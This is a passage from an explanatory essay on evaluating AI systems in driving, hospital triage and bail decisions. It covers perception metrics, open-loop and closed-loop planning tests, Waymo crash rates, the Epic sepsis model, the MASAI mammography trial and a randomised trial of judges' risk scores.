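A is the detector, s is the sensor data, A(s) is the list of objects the detector reports, and o* is the true list. The planner gives a probability p to each position xₖ that the car might occupy at a future moment k, and the sum runs over the next few seconds. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

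D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

It is zero if the two sets are identical, so a perfect detector scores zero.

Suppose the planner chooses only between driving on and braking. Given the true objects, it assigns a probability of 90% to driving on and 10% to braking. If the perception model falsely detects a car ahead, the probabilities become 10% and 90%, and the KL divergence D is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or 1.76. If it falsely detects a car behind, they become 88% and 12%, and D is only 0.002. Average precision would count one false detection in each case.

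Philion and colleagues checked PKL against human judgement using 75 scenes in which PKL and a standard score gave opposite rankings of which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. Online workers chose the same ranking as PKL in 79% of 730 responses, although some of their comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task. PKL measures how much a plan changes, whether or not the change is dangerous, so a needless stop can score as badly as a failure to stop.

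The score also depends on the planner, and *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns against comparing scores from different planners. The planner that Philion and colleagues trained receives the positions of objects over the previous two seconds, without their labels. Herzberg's changing labels in Tempe would not have affected its plan, so Uber's perception software might well have received a good PKL score. To expose the flaw, Uber would have had to run the test with its own prediction software, which discarded the history of her positions.

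In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) measured how often better perception leads to worse driving decisions. They ran the same detector on low-resolution and high-resolution images, passed both results to the same driving software, and scored the decisions against the true scene. In two example scenes, the detector found a bus only at high resolution. In the first scene, the bus was in the car's way, and the car rightly slowed down. In the second, the bus was off to the side, but the software got its position wrong and braked hard.

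The sharper images usually did not change the driving decision. When they did, they made it worse in 34% to 62% of cases, depending on the data and the driving software. On one set of recordings, the sharper images still removed about half of the total braking error, because the improvements were larger than the harms. On another, with 850 scenes, Cong and Luong found no reliable benefit. The same detection could also help one driving system and hurt another, which happened in 40 of the 79 moments when the change affected both systems being compared.

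Standard detection scores can still be useful. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 detectors into the same simulated car and counted collisions. Average precision had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions, compared with 0.77 for the average change in the planned path. Giving more weight to nearby objects raised the correlation for average precision to about 0.95. They used a single planner and did not test PKL itself. Both findings can be true, because a detector that is better on average can cause fewer crashes even if many of its individual improvements backfire. A simple score can therefore help a developer choose between detectors, but it won't guarantee that a particular upgrade is safe.

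More recent metrics are meant to measure danger more directly. *EPSM* (2025) combines errors about objects and lanes into one safety score. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates how much effort the car would need to avoid a collision after each perception error, without requiring a complete driving system.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

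Planning software raises a similar problem. In an open-loop test, the software proposes a path at each moment of a recorded human drive. Evaluators score the path, but the recording continues as the human drove. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the software's plan, in a simulator or on a road, so its actions affect what it encounters next. Software that drifts a few centimetres towards the kerb every second can do well in an open-loop test because each new frame puts the car back in the middle of the lane, but in a closed-loop test the drift adds up until the car is on the pavement.

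Other differences add to the disagreement. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop scores often penalise a reasonable path that the human didn't take, and that the surrounding traffic typically doesn't react. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction errors could drive very differently.

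The same change can improve a system's results on one kind of test and worsen them on the other. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted a published planner to a new vehicle with a common training method. Its open-loop score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but its collision rate in closed-loop simulation also rose, from 4.4% to 12.2%. The training had rewarded paths that were good as a whole, but the car follows only the first part of each path before it plans again. A slight speed error in that first part barely affected the score, but the car repeated it with every new plan. When Zhu and colleagues instead trained the planner on the results of its own repeated decisions, its closed-loop success rate reached 95.2%, up from 82.2% before any adaptation.

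How well open-loop tests predict closed-loop results depends on what they measure. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) compared 83 planners. The distance between a planner's path and the human driver's barely predicted closed-loop performance. The best open-loop score, which checks for things like collisions and progress, accounted for about 70% of the variation in that performance. They raised this to 80% by adding artificial views from places the car might have reached after four seconds, so the test also covered recovery from small mistakes.

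Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published open-loop and closed-loop benchmark results for eight planners. The overall open-loop score ranked the planners in nearly the same order as the closed-loop test, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the part of the score that counts collisions had a correlation of only 0.45, against 0.83 for progress along the route. The planner with the best collision score came fifth in the closed-loop test, which penalises slow driving. The high overall correlation is therefore weaker evidence about safety than it appears. The comparison also included only eight planners, and their collision scores varied little, from 97.8 to 99.5.

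Researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo got a more encouraging result in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). They trained models of one design at different sizes, and the larger ones did better in both kinds of test. They argue that earlier studies compared models that differed in design, size and training goal, and that any of these differences could have kept scores in the two tests from rising together. The result from Zhu and colleagues fits this explanation, since they changed the training goal. An open-loop score is more trustworthy when an engineer enlarges an existing model than when a buyer compares models from two suppliers.

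Closed-loop simulation has its own weakness, because simulated sensors and vehicles behave differently from real ones. Testers therefore eventually have to count what happens on real roads. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi and Flores Valdez, 2025) examines the gap between simulation and reality by comparing the same driving software in simulation, on a small physical car and in two setups that combine them.

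### How many miles show that a car is safe

Serious crashes are so rare that a short record without one proves little. Suppose a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability that it drives n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest crash rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, we set this probability to 5%:

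(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. In the early 2010s, about 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. Just to show that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers, a company would need 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. If it replaced the software halfway through, half of those miles would be evidence about the old software.

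By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Its published comparison with human drivers groups deaths and serious injuries together, because they happen often enough in combination to give results sooner than deaths alone. Waymo had no such crashes in three of its five areas. For each of those areas, the rule of three estimates how high the true crash rate could still be.

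| Area | Driverless miles | Highest plausible rate of serious crashes per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's record in Los Angeles is strong evidence that its cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In Austin the margin is small. Waymo has had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but average human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without one, so that result doesn't show that its cars are safer there.

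Across all five areas, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about three instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (about 180 instead of 1,020). These figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

The human baseline comes from police reports of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because the US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three-quarters. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they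 are.

Waymo chose the method and supplied the data, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles was 68% lower than for human drivers. Self-driving companies have to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers had to decide which crashes a human driver would probably have reported to the police. They kept only 22% of the 736 crashes on record for all companies. The 68% reduction is smaller than the one Waymo found, but it covers fewer miles and a wider range of crashes, so the two results don't contradict each other.

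ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data*, an article on a car news site, objects to Waymo's baseline, the average human driver. That driver's car may be very old and lack modern safety aids, whereas Waymo's cars are new. A fairer test of the self-driving software would compare it with people driving new cars with features such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo's baseline still suits a city that wants to know what happens when robotaxis replace its current traffic. Rates per mile also leave out any throughput effect, such as extra injuries if cheap robotaxis attract passengers who would otherwise take a train.

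### Finding the component to fix

Fleet data measure the deployed system well because they include the effects of the sensors, brakes, maintenance and other drivers' behaviour, but this also makes it hard to tell which component to improve. The best clue is the type of crash. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues sorted crashes from Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles into eleven groups, and Waymo has continued to do this. By June 2026, its cars had been in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against a human baseline of 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. Waymo's advantage is clearly smaller there, but the count doesn't show whether its cars detected something late, predicted badly or braked too sharply, or whether the driver behind wasn't paying attention.

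A flaw can also be missing from a fleet's record. Before Herzberg's death, Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Across all of Uber's test locations, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car. None of these incidents would have led an engineer to check what happened to an object's tracking history when its label changed.

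To find the faulty part, investigators have to replay an event with only one component changed. Volvo's simulation did this for the factory brakes. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. But the revision changed several things at once, including how the software combined data from its sensors and the rule that discarded the tracking history, so the result doesn't show which change would have saved her.

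In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend treating the AI in a self-driving car as an untrusted component and having a separate system check it while the car is driving, so that safety doesn't depend on finding every flaw in the model. Volvo's emergency braking could have served as that check in Tempe. But Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a check on perception may also need AI, in which case the two systems' failures may not be independent.

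## Hospital triage: sepsis alerts and breast cancer screening

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need attention or how much they need. Hospitals use AI models for both. Some models warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, and others help decide how many radiologists should examine a breast scan. Researchers have mostly judged sepsis models by comparing the models' scores with patients' records, but a Swedish trial of breast screening randomly assigned about 106,000 women to be screened with or without a model.

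### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, so even a few hours' warning could be valuable. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Staff get an alert if the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen.

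Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, who had 38,455 hospital stays between them. The AUC was only 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the results were:

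| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it triggered alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

Epic and the Michigan researchers had counted different things. Epic developed the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated each case from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients. Results from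 other hospitals were closer to Michigan's than to Epic's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and got an AUC of 0.65.

### When a correct alert changes nothing

Only 183 of the 843 correct alerts were for patients who didn't get antibiotics in good time. The other 660 were for patients who did, so those alerts may have added little. Staff would have had to examine about 38 flagged patients (6,971 / 183) to find one whose treatment was late, compared with about eight for each correct alert.

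Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked at the timing more closely in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers then recalculated the model's accuracy without the scores that came too late to help.

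| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff had acted as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUC is slightly worse than guessing. One reason is probably that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score rose when a doctor already suspected an infection. Some of the drop might happen with any model, because less is known about a patient early in a stay. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model's median lead time in two county emergency departments was zero minutes.

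An alert can also come before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis and still be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition that developers use to train many sepsis models.

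False alerts take time to check, and staff who see too many start to ignore alerts, including correct ones, which is known as alert fatigue. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a model might strike a reasonable balance if 60% of the patients it flags have the condition. The Michigan figure of 12% is far below that. But this figure measures the burden on staff, and researchers would have to watch how staff respond to alerts to measure fatigue.

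### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that hospitals can train further on their own patients' records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. The new version was better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only scores from before staff first acted, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first action, depending on the site.

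Most alerts are still false. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copies another's setting may get far more or far fewer alerts than it expects. The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour of a visit without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases.

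Testing a model while staff are using it can also make it look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture to look for infection and had given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, so a patient may meet the definition because of the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, although the share of patients with sepsis didn't change noticeably after the hospitals installed the model. A silent test, in which the model calculates scores that nobody sees, avoids the problem but can't show how staff would react.

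Two silent tests of the new version show how much its measured accuracy depends on the method of counting. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three common definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the model in two ways, using one definition for both. Scoring by each patient's highest score gave an AUC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every correct one. Scoring the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences, gave an AUC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. Scoring by patient ignores false alerts that sepsis patients set off early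 in their stay. Its results also look better because half of the patients without sepsis went home within five hours, which left little time for a false alert.

Hospitals often limit alerts by muting them for several hours after the first one, and Wong and colleagues recommend this. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than guessing, because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. The simulation may be too pessimistic, since a nurse who checks a patient after the first alert may keep monitoring them. Still, a hospital would get a misleading result if it tested the model without the muting rule it uses in practice.

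### Time to treatment and deaths

A randomised trial suggests that even the original version could be useful. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned emergency patients to care with or without alerts from Epic's model. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of such trials, 598 of the patients had sepsis. With the alerts, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours rather than 3.0, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, rather than 22.5.

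The system also notified a pharmacist automatically. In ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, Tarabichi said that pharmacists appreciated it most, because they felt more connected to the doctors' decisions. The trial measured the effect of the model and the pharmacist together, so it can't show whether a simpler alert to the same pharmacist would have saved as much time.

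More accurate models don't always save more time. In a randomised trial at a Thai hospital, which the same review describes, a model with an AUC of 0.93 cut the median time to antibiotics only from 50 minutes to 46, because the staff were already fast. In another trial, researchers switched on alerts for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, at different sites in random order. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that treatment rates were 39.0% with visible alerts and 38.9% without. In *Do Customized Electronic Health Records Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians*, Shimabukuro, Kangelaris and colleagues found that a custom alert didn't speed up antibiotic orders, although it may have been more accurate and timely than Epic's.

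The evidence on deaths is weaker. After Kamran and colleagues published their results, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other studies had linked the model to 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared patients at one health system before and after staff began to see an early detection model's results in August 2024. Afterwards, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with 1.82% predicted from data on earlier patients.

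That is a third fewer deaths among all inpatients. If only about one in three hospital deaths involves sepsis, the model would have had to prevent nearly all the sepsis deaths to produce this drop by itself, so something else probably contributed. The period with the model ended on 26 December, before most of the winter, whereas the earlier period included a whole winter. Sepsis was also less common in the later period, so the patients may have been healthier to begin with.

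Studies of other sepsis models have similar weaknesses. HealthDay's *AI Model for Early Prediction of Sepsis Improves Outcomes* reports that sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments installed a model called COMPOSER, but this was also a before-and-after comparison. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a five-hospital study of another system, TREWS, in which the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among sepsis patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours. Clinicians may have responded fastest to the patients with the clearest symptoms, who could also have been easier to treat. The study also compared fast responses to the model with slow ones, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the model.

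### The Swedish breast screening trial

In Sweden's standard breast screening, two radiologists examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. European guidelines recommend this double reading, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to sustain it because they have too few experienced radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a way to screen with fewer readings.

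The model Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The model also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. Most of the reduction in work comes from the choice of threshold. If a tenth of mammograms score 10, radiologists do 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the actual reduction in the trial was 44%.

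Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this pathway or to standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports how many interval cancers followed, meaning cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening was due. The table combines these results with detection rates from an earlier analysis of all the women in the trial.

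| | With the model | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In MASAI, interval cancers were 12% less common with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more), so the trial is not good evidence that the model reduces them. The trial was designed to test whether the new pathway was at most 20% worse than the old one, and the new pathway narrowly met that standard. This is good evidence that hospitals can save a lot of radiologists' time without a large increase in missed cancers.

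The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mainly from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With the model, sensitivity was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%.

Women were assigned to the two groups at random, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. Doctors diagnosed about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the group with the model and 6.8 in the other. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest would come from undetected cancers in the second group, which a later screening will find or which would never have caused any trouble. Detecting a harmless cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that the woman doesn't need. The European Cancer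 Prevention Organization's panel thinks the extra detections are a real benefit, because most of these cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would help settle whether they are, but learning whether fewer women die would take longer.

MASAI measured the whole pathway because the researchers assigned women before the first step and counted cancers after the last. Suppose the model gives a tumour a score of 3, and a radiologist trusts the score and misses the tumour. If the woman finds a lump a year later, the researchers count an interval cancer, which they wouldn't if the radiologist had caught the model's mistake. They didn't need to estimate error rates for the model and the radiologists separately, or assume that their errors were independent. They could also learn about later cancers in women whom the radiologists had cleared,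 whereas in the earlier bail example the outcome for jailed defendants stays unknown.

However, the trial can't show which part of the pathway led to the extra cancers being found. It may have been the help with detection, the second reading of high-scoring mammograms, or radiologists looking harder when they saw a score of 10.

### Other hospitals, thresholds and versions

The 44% reduction in work applies only where two radiologists would otherwise read every mammogram. In the United States, usually only one does, so the same pathway would increase readings by about 10%, from 100 to 110 per 100 women. Its effect on cancer detection could also differ.

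A hospital could also change the threshold, for example by having two radiologists read mammograms that score 9 as well, or by having nobody read those that score 1. MASAI tested neither option. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* examines a different use of the software, as an extra reader alongside two radiologists, which may find more cancers but doesn't save the radiologists any work.

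MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and its final results came out three years after the last women joined. By then a newer version was available. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. It did not improve on interval cancers, giving the top score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for version 1.7.

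In MASAI's pathway, the update would therefore send more cancers to two radiologists, but mostly ones that radiologists can already find. The benefit would depend on how many of these a single radiologist would have missed, and testing the model alone can't measure that. Repeating the trial for every update would take too long. A hospital could instead test each update on old mammograms and then track its own rates of cancer detection and interval cancers, although a rise in interval cancers would take a year or two to appear.

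### How models change the people who use them

MASAI's totals include any automation bias among the radiologists, but they don't show how much there was. To measure it, researchers have to control the suggestions radiologists see. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, and the most experienced were the least affected. Because the researchers chose how often the suggestions were wrong, the experiment shows that the bias exists but not how many cancers it causes radiologists to miss in practice.

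The bias matters most when nobody else will check the case. As in the pharmacy example, a person who misses more of the model's errors multiplies the risk from all of them. In MASAI's pathway, a low score meant that only one radiologist read the mammogram, and the score may also have reassured that radiologist.

One way to protect radiologists' judgement is to hide the model's result until they have made up their minds. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the model's assessment. If the model's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional double reading, but it requires two radiologists for every mammogram, so a hospital that adopts it would not get the time savings seen in MASAI.

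People may also get worse at working without the model. Some of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinicians, rates the evidence of benefit from AI as strongest in colonoscopy and breast screening, because randomised trials support its use in both. But those trials test doctors while they have the model's help. A 2025 Polish study compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it for other patients. The doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients after the introduction.

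Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't prove it. The researchers compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could also have lowered the detection rate. They had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI. A stronger study would choose at random which clinics get the model first, and regularly test how well doctors at all the clinics perform without it.

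If doctors lose skill, the baseline for measuring the model's benefit falls. Suppose doctors find growths in 25 of every 100 patients on their own and in 30 with a model. After two years of using it, they find growths in only 20 on their own but still 30 with the model. In a new trial, the model would appear to help doctors find growths in 10 more patients per 100 instead of 5. It would seem twice as useful, although patients examined with it are no better off than before and those examined without it are worse off. The clinic would notice only if it had kept records of its detection rates from before it bought the model.

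## Risk scores for judges: a trial of advice that a person may ignore

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit a crime before trial. Judges may ignore it. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, showed judges one of these scores in a randomly chosen half of bail hearings to test whether it helped. When a judge demanded bail from someone, the researchers couldn't see what that person would have done if released without having to post it, so they couldn't just count the judges' mistakes. The Swedish breast screening trial largely avoided this problem.

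### From arrest record to bail decision

The score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions use. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes the pipeline in Dane County. Each morning, staff enter the age, current charge and criminal history of newly arrested people into a program. Race and gender are not inputs. A formula with fixed weights produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second formula combines these with the county's policies and recommends release conditions. A judge, whom the county calls a commissioner, then decides.

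The judge mainly chooses between a signature bond, for which the person pays nothing, and cash bail, which requires the person to deposit a sum before going free. The type of bond doesn't determine who stays in jail, because some people pay cash bail and some people with signature bonds are held for other reasons, such as an immigration hold. Each hearing lasts three to seven minutes. The judge also reads a police affidavit and hears a prosecutor and a public defender, who may mention a job or a family that the formula doesn't consider.

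In the trial, a random draw decided whether the judge and the lawyers received a printout of the scores and the recommendation. A before-and-after comparison would have been confounded by other changes in the county. Ten months before it introduced the score, the county had adopted a rule that cut the median wait for a hearing from 64.5 hours to 47.7. It also began offering text-message reminders of court dates the same spring it introduced the score.

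### The outcomes that nobody sees

The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines whose outcome anyone can observe. For bail, there are four combinations of the judge's decision and the defendant's likely behaviour:

| | No new arrest if released | New arrest if released |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Correct release (observed) | Wrongful release (observed) |
| Cash bail | Needless cash bail (hidden) | Justified cash bail (hidden) |

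A court eventually learns how a person released on a signature bond behaves. It doesn't learn how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, because even someone who pays the bail and stays out of trouble might have behaved differently without money at stake. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that bail decisions censor the outcomes that risk scores are designed to predict, and that this problem is common outside criminal justice. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

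Researchers can't safely fill in the hidden row by looking at similar people who went free, because the judge may have demanded bail over a threat described in an affidavit that isn't in the researchers' data. If judges act on information missing from the data, the method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible results for an algorithm. To get an exact result, analysts have to assume that the recorded data account for the judge's choices.

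### What a random draw can measure exactly

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem by using the random assignment of the advice, which doesn't require any judge to release or detain people at random. An example with invented counts for 1,000 defendants in each group shows how this works.

| | Judge alone | Judge with score | Change |
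|---|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest | 560 | 590 | +30 |
| Released, new arrest | 140 | 130 | −10 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 | −20 |
| Needless cash bail (part of the row above) | Unknown | Unknown | −30 |

The score led to 10 fewer wrongful releases, which the court can count directly. The number of needless bails is unknown in both groups, but the change can be calculated. Because the groups were drawn at random, about the same number of people in each would have avoided a new arrest if released. If that number is 700, the judge alone demanded needless bail from 700 − 560 = 140 people, and the judge with the score from 700 − 590 = 110. If it is 800, the figures are 240 and 210. The difference is 30 either way, so together with the 10 fewer wrongful releases, the score prevented 40 mistakes per 1,000 cases.

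The two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. Let w be the harm of a needless bail divided by the harm of a wrongful release. The weighted error rate is then

error = P(wrongful release) + w × P(needless bail)

and the change that the score causes is

[P₁(released, new arrest) − P₀(released, new arrest)] − w × [P₁(released, no new arrest) − P₀(released, no new arrest)]

P₁ is a share of the cases with the score, and P₀ is a share of the cases without it. The court can observe every term. With w = 1, the example gives −0.010 − 0.030 = −0.040.

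This works only if chance decides whether the judge sees the score, and every case has some chance of being in either group. Showing the score must also affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's bail decision. This condition would fail if a judge told a defendant about a high score and that changed how the defendant behaved. Whether the judge sees the score in one case must also not affect decisions in other cases. But the researchers don't need to know everything the judge knew, which is a big advantage over studies of ordinary court records.

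### Why the algorithm alone gets only a range

The algorithm never decided a case by itself, but researchers can calculate what it would have recommended in every case. Replacing the judge with the algorithm would change the result only where the two disagree. In the invented judge-alone group, suppose there are 220 disagreements:

| Judge's decision | Algorithm's recommendation | People | New arrest if released | No new arrest if released |
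|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Cash bail | 160 | 40 | 120 |
| Cash bail | Release | 60 | Unknown | Unknown |

For the 160 people in the first row, the algorithm would have prevented 40 wrongful releases and added 120 needless bails, a net increase of 80 mistakes. For the other 60, let u be the number who would have had a new arrest if released. The algorithm would have added u wrongful releases and avoided 60 − u needless bails. The total change is

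80 + u − (60 − u) = 20 + 2u

Since u can be anything from 0 to 60, the algorithm alone would have made between 20 and 140 more mistakes per 1,000 cases than the judge.

Data from the other group can narrow this range. Suppose the algorithm recommends release for 600 people in each group. The judge alone released 540 of them, of whom 100 had a new arrest and 440 didn't. The judge with the score released 570, of whom 105 had a new arrest and 465 didn't. The two sets of 600 should be alike, so if everyone in the first set had been released, at least 105 would have had a new arrest. Only 100 of those arrests are in the records, so at least 5 of the 60 hidden cases would have had one. By the same reasoning, at least 465 − 440 = 25 of the 60 would not have had a new arrest. So u is between 5 and 35, and the algorithm alone makes between 30 and 90 more mistakes.

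The general formula for the width of the range is

width = (1 + w) × [P(A) − max P(A, released, new arrest) − max P(A, released, no new arrest)]

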